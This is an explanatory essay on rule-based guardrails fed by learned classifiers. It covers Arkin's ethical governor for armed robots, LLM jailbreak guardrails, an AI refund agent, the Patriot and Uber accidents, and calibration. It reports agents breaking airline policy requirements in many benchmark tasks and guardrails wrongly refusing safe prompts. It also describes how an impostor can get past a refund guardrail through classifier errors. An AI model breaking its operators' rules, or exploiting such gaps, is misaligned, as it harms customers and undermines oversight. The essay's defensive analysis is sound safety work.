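# Rule-based guardrails and the calibration of the classifiers that feed them

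## How a rule-based guardrail gets its facts from classifiers

A guardrail is a component that checks an action or an output before it takes effect, and permits it, blocks it, changes it or refers it to a person. A rule-based guardrail does this with explicit rules about predicates, which are statements that a rule treats as either true or false, such as "the target is a combatant", "the request is harmful" or "the customer is the account holder". Designers like these guardrails because anyone can read the rule and see which part stopped an action. A program can check some predicates against a record, for instance by comparing an amount of money with a limit. But many of the most important predicates have no record to check, so designers use a classifier, which is a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes and sometimes sorts them wrongly.

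### One decision through the ethical governor

An early and much-discussed example is the prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots that Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented in 2009. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) write in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that it can let a proposed lethal action through, replace it with a permissible alternative, or replace it with no action.

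The rules are records in a database, which the group calls constraints. Each constraint has a type (prohibition or obligation) and an origin, either in the laws of war or in the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. A flag marks it as active or inactive for the mission, and a classification helps to order the constraints. There is a short and a long description for human readers. The last field is the logical form, which the governor evaluates. Constraints from the laws of war sit in a long-term store that takes two keys to change; those for a particular mission sit in a short-term one. The group's own example is a prohibition on attacking cultural property, with this logical form:

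`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

In other words, if perception has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark, the robot may not fire.

The perception system first reports each relevant object as a pair $(p, \lambda)$, where $p$ is a class such as combatant or noncombatant and $\lambda$ is a measure of certainty. Most people would now call $\lambda$ a score, a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier gives for a predicate being true. Each class also has a threshold $\tau$, which someone sets before the mission and which can differ between missions. According to Tufts University course slides on Arkin's formalism, the response is null when $\lambda < \tau$, and otherwise the designer may attach any response. So the robot may not fire on a target whose $\lambda$ is below $\tau$, though it can manoeuvre to get a better look.

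Once $\lambda$ reaches $\tau$, a module called the evidence generator can assert that the target is discriminated. It posts this assertion on a shared list, the evidence blackboard, along with others, such as that the target is inside the kill zone or close to a medical facility. The governor recomputes the whole list every time the controller proposes an action. An interpreter then fetches the active constraints and checks the prohibitions. If any prohibition is true, the governor suppresses the action and reports which constraint was responsible. Otherwise, the interpreter checks the obligations, at least one of which must be true, because the robot may fire only when its orders require it to. Finally, the governor searches over weapons and release positions for a way to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If no option keeps the damage within what the target's military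 importance allows, the robot does not fire.

The group ran this in a simulator. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, an unmanned aircraft comes upon enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack because its default is to attack any enemy it has discriminated. The blackboard includes assertions that the target is within the kill zone, has been discriminated, is a muster of troops and is near a cultural landmark, in this case the cemetery. Both conditions of the prohibition are met, so the governor suppresses the attack.

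In another scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, an apartment building on another and a parked taxi nearby. No prohibition rules out an attack outright, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor searches for a release position. It rejects one from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, and chooses one that spares both buildings but may kill anyone in the taxi.

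With $\tau$ at 0.8, a convoy that perception identified with a certainty $\lambda$ of 0.81 produces the same assertion as one identified with a certainty of 0.99, and no later step in the published algorithm refers to $\lambda$. When the governor weighs the people in the taxi against the convoy, it therefore treats the convoy as an enemy convoy, however certain the identification was.

The predicates on the blackboard also get their values in different ways. TargetDiscriminated is a learned predicate, meaning that its value comes from a classifier. Whether the target lies inside the kill zone is much closer to an exact predicate, one that a program reads from a record, because it requires only a position and a boundary on a map, though the position can be wrong. The logical form of a constraint doesn't show which of its predicates are learned and which are exact.

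### What the governor takes as given

Arkin's group acknowledged this weak point in 2009, calling it "a major assumption" of the research that a robot could discriminate targets accurately and attach uncertainty measures, despite the fog of war. They had not yet settled how the governor would combine evidence from different sources about a target, and said only that the method would likely be probabilistic. They also did not define what a $\lambda$ of 0.9 means, in particular whether nine in ten targets given that value would really be combatants, which is the question of calibration.

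Both scenarios also begin after the aircraft has correctly identified the target. The group gives no value of $\lambda$ for either, and neither includes a mistake such as taking a farm truck for a tank. This is a sensible way to test a logic engine, but it provides almost no evidence about how often such a robot would attack the wrong people. The group offered it only as a demonstration of feasibility.

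Arkin has returned to the assumption several times since. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues conceded that discrimination of the required quality was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to overtake people eventually, thanks to faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many vantage points. Arkin made a similar forecast, which critics of autonomous weapons dispute, in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, and estimated that the use of ethical software on the battlefield was "a decade or two away". Arkin also argues there that a robot can wait when it is unsure of a target, because it has no need to protect itself. In the governor's terms, which Arkin does not use for this argument, its commanders can set a high threshold $\tau$. That reduces the number of wrong attacks only if $\lambda$ tends to be lower for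 misidentified targets.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reuses the convoy, the hospital and the taxi, and its example again opens with a convoy that the aircraft has already "encountered and discriminated". But the paper also proposes simulating many variants of a mission and scoring the weapon system's behaviour in each. The simulator would expose target sensing, among other things, to the scorers, which would begin to test the assumption that the governor's facts are correct. The paper reports no scores, so how good those facts are is still an open question sixteen years on.

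### The same structure around a language model

Guardrails for language models use different terms but have much the same structure. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built one called *LLMSymGuard*, which they later renamed ConceptGuard. It is meant to stop a model from answering jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. It takes its facts from inside the model.

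A language model produces a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt. Because activations are hard to interpret directly, Aswal and Hudelot trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses them as a longer list of features, only a few of which fire at any moment. The hope is that each feature tracks something a person could name. They used activations from the first block of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 1,500 harmful prompts, and got 8,192 features. All but 473 hardly ever fired. Of those 473, 339 responded to boilerplate, including one that fired on the word "here" in a stock opening phrase that all the prompts shared. The other 134 had some recognisable content, such as crime and how to evade the police.

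Each of the 134 becomes a predicate:

$$\phi_r = 1 \text{ if } h_r > \tau_r, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $h_r$ is how strongly feature $r$ fires and $\tau_r$ is that feature's own threshold, for example its mean activation plus two and a half standard deviations. (An activation can exceed 1, so it is a score only in a loose sense.) In the general form of the rule, AND joins predicates into clauses, OR joins the clauses, and the guardrail blocks the prompt if any clause is true. Apart from the source of the numbers, the thresholding step is the one in the governor.

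Aswal and Hudelot tested several rules on 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts. A rule that blocks only when all 134 features fire blocked nothing. A rule that blocks when any feature fires caught 232 harmful prompts but also blocked 228 safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The best compromise required eight different features to fire on the same token, and it caught 197 harmful prompts. The model's own safety training caught 54, and Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained for this task, caught 98 without blocking any safe prompts.

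Taken literally, $\phi_r$ means only that feature $r$ fired, so it cannot be wrong. It can be wrong when someone reads it as a claim about the prompt, such as "this concerns illegal activity". That reading is imprecise, because every one of the 134 features responded to several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded strongly to the same broad category, illegal and dangerous activities. The rule's output is therefore much easier to check against the facts than any single predicate in it.

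PL-Guard, a more recent system, has predicates with ordinary names, such as `harmful_request` and `refused_response`. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, give a language model the user's prompt, the draft response and a description of one predicate, and look at the probabilities $q^T$ and $q^F$ that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word. The score is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q^T}{q^T + q^F}$$

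so that probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.75. At this point PL-Guard departs from the governor. It does not turn each score into a yes or a no. It feeds the scores into the rules through ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, and compares only the resulting probability of each rule with a threshold, which the experiments set at 0.5. The threshold has moved to the end of the process. It is still there, because the guardrail must in the end either leave the response alone or have the model write another.

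Some robotics work relies even more on learning to supply the facts. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) presents NEUPRO, in which people write the safety rules in first-order logic and the system learns to evaluate the predicates from the robot's raw observations. Training a separate classifier for every predicate would require a label for every predicate in every scene, which becomes more work as objects and rules multiply. NEUPRO can also learn from labels on whole rules, by sending the error signal back through the logic to the predicates. This saves a lot of labelling but carries some risk, because a label that marks a two-part condition as false does not show which part made it false.

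### Counting the errors

The table below shows the false positives and false negatives of ConceptGuard's best rule, treated as a single classifier for the predicate RequestHarmful. The counts are calculated from the rates that Aswal and Hudelot report.

| | RequestHarmful asserted | RequestHarmful not asserted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request is harmful | 197 (true positives) | 53 (false negatives) | 250 |
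| Request is safe | 54 (false positives) | 196 (true negatives) | 250 |

A false positive occurs when the system asserts a predicate that is false, and a false negative occurs when it fails to assert one that is true. With one score and one threshold, raising the threshold can only remove false positives and add false negatives, and lowering it can only do the reverse.

The counts probably overstate the rule's performance somewhat. Aswal and Hudelot searched over thresholds and settings for the largest gap between the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of safe prompts blocked. The search needed safe prompts, and the only ones they describe are the 250 in the test, so they may have tuned the rule on the same prompts they used to test it. They also chose the even split between harmful and safe prompts. If one request in a hundred were harmful and the rates stayed the same, then out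 of 10,000 requests the rule would catch 79 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 2,140 of the 9,900 safe ones, so nearly everything it blocked would be safe.

Someone also has to decide which row a case belongs in. Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts and used a separate language model to label the final responses. By that model's labels, the unguarded system gave harmful help on 44 of the unsafe prompts and PL-Guard on 1, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 5 to 36. A cruder check, which looks for stock refusal phrases, counted 85 refusals instead of 36. They have good reason to trust the language model more, since the phrase check wrongly counts caveats as refusals, but they treat the model's labels as estimates too.

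False positives and false negatives have opposite effects in different systems. In a guardrail that looks for harm, a false positive blocks something innocent and a false negative lets harm through, which is how Chatterji and colleagues use the terms. For TargetDiscriminated in the ethical governor, a false positive can lead the governor to permit an attack on the wrong people, while a false negative spares a legitimate target. It is therefore safer to use "false positive" and "false negative" only for single predicates and to have separate terms for errors by the guardrail as a whole. A wrong permission lets through an action that the guardrail should have stopped, and a wrong block stops an action that it should have allowed.

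### A refund rule

A civilian example with fewer moving parts makes the bookkeeping easier. Suppose that a shop runs an AI agent that deals with customers and can send money back to them. A guardrail releases a refund only if this rule comes out true:

`IdentityMatched AND NOT FraudSuspected AND AmountWithinLimit`

IdentityMatched and FraudSuspected are learned predicates. One classifier compares what the customer has provided with the account and scores how likely it is that they belong together; another looks at the order history and the conversation and scores how likely fraud is. AmountWithinLimit is exact. The program looks up the amount and compares it with the shop's limit. The limit is a cut-off too, but on a known sum of money, so the predicate can be wrong only if the record is. For a customer who asks for 80 dollars back, the guardrail might have this in front of it:

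| Predicate | Kind | Input | Cut-off | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IdentityMatched | learned | score 0.93 | 0.90 | true |
| FraudSuspected | learned | score 0.12 | 0.30 | false |
| AmountWithinLimit | exact | 80 dollars | 200 dollars | true |

The rule is true, so the payment is sent. An identity score of 0.89 would have produced a false negative on IdentityMatched, and the rule would have wrongly blocked the payment to the same honest customer. A false positive on FraudSuspected would also have blocked it.

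Suppose the customer is an impostor with a good set of stolen details, and the scores are the same as those in the table. IdentityMatched is then a false positive and FraudSuspected is a false negative. The impostor gets the refund, and the guardrail's log records that three conditions were met and the rule was applied correctly.

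## What a rule guarantees when its facts may be wrong

Many people recommend rule-based guardrails because a rule seems to offer a guarantee that training cannot give a model. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) make this case for AI agents in commercial software in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They argue that because one leaked patient database or irreversible payment can do a company great damage, the company needs to know whether it can rule certain actions out, even when someone is attacking the system, and not just how the agent usually behaves. They call rules that program code enforces "symbolic guardrails".

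Spelled out, the argument for the guarantee goes like this:

1. The rule is correct: if its predicates really have the values it requires, the action is not a forbidden one.
2. The engine is correct: it evaluates the rule without mistakes, and no action takes effect without going through it.
3. The facts are true: each predicate has the same value in the guardrail as in the world.
4. So no forbidden action takes effect.

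Because the engine is a program, a proof can establish that it works correctly. A proof can also establish that a rule follows a written policy, for example that no combination of values releases a refund when the guardrail has recorded a suspicion of fraud. Whether the policy forbids the right things is a matter of judgement. But no proof about the program can establish that a customer is the account holder, since that depends on facts outside the program.

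Let $\varphi$ be the true values of the predicates, $\hat\varphi$ the values the guardrail uses, and $R$ the rule. The proof establishes that an action takes effect only if $R(\hat\varphi)$ is "permit", but the company wants to know that an action takes effect only if $R(\varphi)$ is "permit". These conditions are the same if $\hat\varphi = \varphi$, so the company has only a conditional guarantee that no forbidden action takes effect if the guardrail's facts are true. The impostor's refund in the previous section is consistent with this guarantee.

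A conditional guarantee is still useful because a customer can't talk the agent into skipping the check, and a forbidden action can take effect only when at least one predicate is wrong. The chance of wrongly permitting an action is therefore no higher than the chance that at least one predicate is wrong. It's usually much lower, because only some errors make the rule permit a forbidden action.

### Polarity

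The polarity of a predicate is whether asserting it pushes the rule towards permission or towards blocking. In the refund rule, `IdentityMatched AND NOT FraudSuspected AND AmountWithinLimit`, asserting IdentityMatched pushes towards permission, so its dangerous error is a false positive. FraudSuspected is negated, so asserting it pushes towards blocking, and its dangerous error is a false negative.

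If the shop's engineers rename FraudSuspected to LooksLegitimate, flip its score and threshold, and drop the NOT, the guardrail behaves the same way, but the dangerous error is now a false positive. A buyer therefore can't infer anything about wrong permissions from a vendor's claim that a classifier has a 2% false positive rate without knowing where in the rule the predicate will go.

Arkin's constraint is trickier. It is a prohibition, which works like a NOT in front of the whole formula `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`. Read alone, it gives both predicates a blocking polarity, and a false negative on TargetDiscriminated looks dangerous because it switches the prohibition off. But the governor also withholds fire from any target that it has not discriminated. Write $D$ for TargetDiscriminated and $L$ for the landmark predicate, and leave aside the obligations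 and the collateral damage. The governor then permits an attack when

$$D \land \lnot(D \land L) = D \land \lnot L$$

so $D$ pushes towards permission after all. Anyone who read its polarity off the constraint alone would guard against the wrong error.

| Predicate | Asserting it pushes towards | Can cause a wrong permission | Can cause a wrong block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IdentityMatched | permission | false positive | false negative |
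| FraudSuspected | blocking | false negative | false positive |
| AmountWithinLimit | permission | false positive, if the record is wrong | false negative, if the record is wrong |
| TargetDiscriminated | permission | false positive | false negative |
| TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark | blocking | false negative | false positive |

Each entry is worded "can cause" because the other predicates may still prevent the error's effect. For example, an impostor whom the identity classifier accepts gets no money if the fraud classifier flags them.

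If every predicate in a rule has a fixed polarity, the rule can guarantee no wrong permissions even when some facts are wrong, as long as every error is in the blocking direction. Correcting such errors could only move the rule towards permission, so if it permits an action on the mistaken values, it would also permit it on the true ones. For the refund rule, the guarantee needs only that the guardrail never accepts an impostor's identity and never misses a fraud. No classifier achieves that either, but these are the two error rates that matter if the shop wants to avoid paying the wrong people.

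### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Official investigations of two fatal accidents illustrate how these errors arise in practice. In both accidents, software classified an object, and fixed rules determined the action based on that class.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The battery had taken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer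 automatically. Simplified, and in the notation of the refund rule, it classified a track as an anti-radiation missile if

`MissileFlightProfile AND NOT FriendlyReply`

and the rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria as it began its descent. Its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so it sent no reply. FriendlyReply blocks a launch when it is true, so its absence helped to permit this one. "No reply" accurately described what the radio had received, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence of an enemy.

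The classifier error is the false positive on "anti-radiation missile". Engineers had programmed the criteria for this predicate, but it plays the same role as a learned one. The board of inquiry thought the criteria were much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when they could have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

The board also concluded that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

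The crew lacked several facts that would have helped. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all the coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

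*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. This account is accurate but incomplete. The British findings suggest that the crew had a flawed rule as well as a false fact, since a sound rule for a sky full of friendly aircraft would have allowed for a broken transponder.

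The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a war in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriots fired on two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. The board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was much lower still. Despite these tiny error rates, Patriots attacked two friendly aircraft while engaging only nine enemy missiles. The board attributed this to a largely automatic protocol that suited heavy missile attacks but fitted this war poorly. It also noted that the encrypted form of IFF had performed badly in many earlier exercises, so this source of the rule's facts was already known to be unreliable.

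### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
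| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but it detected something on the road 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked it from then on. The trouble came from how its rules used the classes. The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it discarded those positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated an object in the class "other" as static, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

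This produced a false negative lasting about four seconds for the predicate "an object is about to enter the car's path", which blocks the action "keep driving" when true. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. A simple calculation from its speed and Uber's limits on automatic braking gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. The flickering classifications might have done no harm if the software had kept the object's earlier positions, and Uber changed it to do so after the crash.

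Two further rules made things worse. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The second rule allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not if it would merely make one less severe. After the delay, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

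Some predicates were missing as well. The design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, except that it might predict such a crossing for an object it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. The emergency rule relied on the operator to intervene but did not check whether the operator was watching the road. A camera in the car recorded the operator, who spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. Uber rarely reviewed such recordings, though it later added real-time monitoring.

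Better facts were probably available. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, which was designed to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variants of the woman's movement, that system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so real results would likely be worse.

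In both accidents, the system seems to have followed its rules, which is what a proof can best guarantee. The Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement, and Uber's software withheld the brakes as designed and reported no faults. The accidents also make it much harder to assume that a rule is correct. A rule that is correct when its facts are true can still be a bad rule for the facts it will actually get, and both sets of designers knew that their facts were unreliable.

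### Replacing learned facts with exact ones

One response is to use fewer learned predicates. If a program can read a fact from a record, it should, and the guarantee then depends only on the record.

To see how far this could go for AI agents, Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems, that cover the security and safety of agents that can operate software tools. Of these, 68 (85%) lacked specific requirements: 49 set no explicit safety requirements, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven contained requirements specific enough to verify, and the remaining five were unclear.

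They then checked which requirements program code could enforce in three benchmarks, one each for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 88 of those 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. This share is weak evidence about agents in general. The group chose the airline and car benchmarks because they already had verifiable rules, and had language models write the policy for the medical assistant, where the share was lowest, at 34 of 57.

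Still, the simple checks were useful. When the airline agent had only a written policy in its prompt, it broke at least one enforceable requirement in 52% of tasks with GPT-4o and in 20% with the newer GPT-5. Adding the guardrail eliminated these violations by design, because it rejects exactly the actions that count as violations. More surprisingly, the agents did not become less useful. The in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, perhaps because an agent that receives an error message can try something else. The airline agent's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

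An exact check can still rely on a fact supplied by a model, which may be wrong. For 6 of the airline agent's 16 tools, the guardrail requires extra information from the agent. To cancel a ticket, for example, the agent has to provide a user ID, which the code compares with the ID of the ticket's owner. If a customer falsely claims to be the owner and the agent accepts the claim, it will provide the owner's ID and the check will pass. Taking the ID from the customer's login would be safer.

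Some requirements can't be turned into exact predicates without changing the rule. The airline's policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to interpret what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead block compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I'd like something for the six hours I lost" has asked, but the new rule still blocks the offer. The designer has replaced a classifier error with a rule error, which may be acceptable for an airline. It is hard to see an equivalent for a predicate like RequestHarmful.

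### Verifying the classifier itself

If the learned predicate has to stay, perhaps someone can prove that the classifier gets it right. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried this for classifiers that detect toxic text. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures, which can never show that none remain.)

The difficulty is to say what "right" means for every possible prompt, since nobody has a formal definition of toxicity. They get round it by working inside the classifier. A language model first turns the prompt into a list of numbers $x$, and a final layer turns that list into a score:

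$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order. The group collected the lists for 10,000 known toxic prompts and drew a box around them, with a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ for each number. They then asked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold $\tau$. Because $\sigma$ preserves order, they had to check only the worst corner:

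$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b$$

Suppose there are two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and $b = 0$, and the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first number and from 0 to 1 in the second. The worst corner is (1, 1), where $z_{\min} = 2 - 1 = 1$ and the score is about 0.73. The whole box therefore has a certificate at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

The group trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box failed for all three, even when the group divided the prompts into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. They present this as a proof of safety holes, but a simpler check had already found some. The best classifier, based on Llama, caught all 100 toxic prompts in a test, but it gave at least one of the 10,000 prompts a score of 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. A single box around all the prompts could not have passed,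 because it would include that prompt.

They also tried a probabilistic guarantee, fitting bell-shaped distributions to the lists of numbers representing the toxic prompts and calculating what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. The 100% applies only to the fitted distribution. At least one real toxic prompt scored 0.07 with BERT, below the lowered threshold, so the classifier would still miss it.

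A box that passed would guarantee that the classifier flags any prompt that lands inside it. Toxic prompts might still land outside, because the certificate covers only the final layer and not the language model that turns words into numbers. The certificate also doesn't cover kinds of harm absent from the 10,000 examples. So this method does not yet show that the facts given to the rule are correct, and a stronger version would still have to start from somebody's labelled examples of what is toxic.

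### Locating the error afterwards

Rules with named predicates can at least make errors easier to find. The NTSB could see each change of class and each lost track in the records of Uber's software, and Uber could then repair the rule that had discarded the positions. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking would have had no such rule to repair.

But records like these show only what the system treated as true, so an investigator needs another source to establish what was true. After the Tornado's loss, the British board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witnesses from both countries. Even so, the Defense Science Board said of the Patriot incidents that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Locating an error helps to prevent another only if someone notices the first, and an online shop that pays an impostor may not find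 out until the real customer gets in touch weeks later, if at all.

### Sharkey, Arkin and the definition of a civilian

All these replies assume that the predicate has a true value, which a better system would get right more often. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey doubts this for the most important predicate in the ethical governor. He argues that a computer can carry out any procedure written down in enough detail, but that nobody has defined a civilian that precisely. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and its 1977 protocol defines civilians mainly by what they are not. The law also protects combatants who are wounded or have surrendered, so even a perfect combatant detector would not reliably identify legitimate targets.

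Learned classifiers weaken the first part of this argument. Nobody has written down an exact procedure for recognising a cat, yet programs that learn from labelled pictures do it very well. The labels and the inputs remain a problem. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives examples in which the facts that matter are not in the picture. Men in many places carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a gravely wounded soldier who lies apart from his comrades may look just like one lying in ambush. People often tell such cases apart by context and by what they expect others to do. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine a computer doing so without human-level general intelligence. Heller's *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges critiques of this kind, including the claim that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law because machines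 lack human understanding.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin partly shares these doubts but argues that robots need only behave more ethically than soldiers, even if they may never be perfectly ethical in battle. Robots feel no fear or anger, and they need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks scenario fulfilment contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. To show how low the human standard is, Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

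This is strong evidence about misconduct, but it does not show how often soldiers misidentify targets, which the comparison requires. A robot without anger would presumably commit fewer acts of revenge, but it could still mistake a farmer for a fighter, just as the Patriot software, which felt no fear, mistook a Tornado jet for a missile. Sparrow also objects to the standard itself, because a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot justify it by pointing out that others kill three.

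Sparrow does think Arkin has a good reply, which is to restrict the weapons to places where discrimination is easier, such as anti-submarine warfare or air combat, where there are few civilians or where military machines look different from civilian ones. This seems right, and it is the most promising way to make TargetDiscriminated a workable predicate. But there were few civilians in the sky when the battery mistook the friendly Tornado for an enemy, so the choice of place should also depend on how easily friends can be told from enemies.

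Arkin's other main argument is that a robot can hold its fire when identification is uncertain. Sparrow further objects that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgements, we cannot trust it to recognise when those judgements are unreliable. This goes too far when applied to identifying targets. A weather forecaster may often be unable to say whether it will rain tomorrow and still be right that it rains on seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance. One can measure whether a classifier's scores are reliable in the same way, and Arkin's argument depends on the result.

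## What calibration means and when a rule needs it

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, as the weather forecaster's probabilities do. To state this exactly, let $s$ be the score and let $Y$ be 1 when the predicate is true and 0 when it is false. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every score $p$ that it gives,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid s = p) = p$$

If a refund guardrail's identity classifier is calibrated, 93% of the customers it scores at 0.93 should be the account holder. That percentage applies to the group as a whole and doesn't identify which customers are in the other 7%.

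Research on guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, mostly uses a slightly different definition of calibration. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares a guard's confidence in its answer with how often that answer is right, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "no". Errors can cancel under this definition. If two scores are equally common, and a predicate is true in 80% of the cases scored 0.9 and none of the cases scored 0.1, then answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Yet the score of 0.9 is ten points too high, and a rule that asserts the predicate at 0.9 is subject to that full error. Most of the published figures below use this definition.

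### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right at a given threshold. Ranking ability is how well its scores rank true cases above false ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure of ranking ability is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case outscores a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

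Calibration is a separate property from both. An example adapted from *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. Suppose 75 of every 100 customers who ask for a refund are genuine, and the shop accepts anyone with an identity score of at least 0.75.

| Classifier | Score for genuine customers | Score for impostors | Average gap between score and truth | AUC | Mistakes per 100 customers |
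| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Right order | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.365 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed order | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.385 | 0 | 100 |

The constant classifier gives every customer the base rate, the share of customers who are genuine, as a score. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it accepts every impostor. The classifier with the right order makes no mistakes but is badly calibrated, since all the customers it scores at 0.76 are genuine and all those it scores at 0.74 are impostors. Reversing its scores hardly changes the average gap but makes every decision wrong.

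### Measuring the gap

Let $c(p)$ be the share of cases scored $p$ in which the predicate is true. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, use three measures of calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,|c(s) - s| \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_p |c(p) - p| \qquad \text{CCE} = \max_p\,(p - c(p))$$

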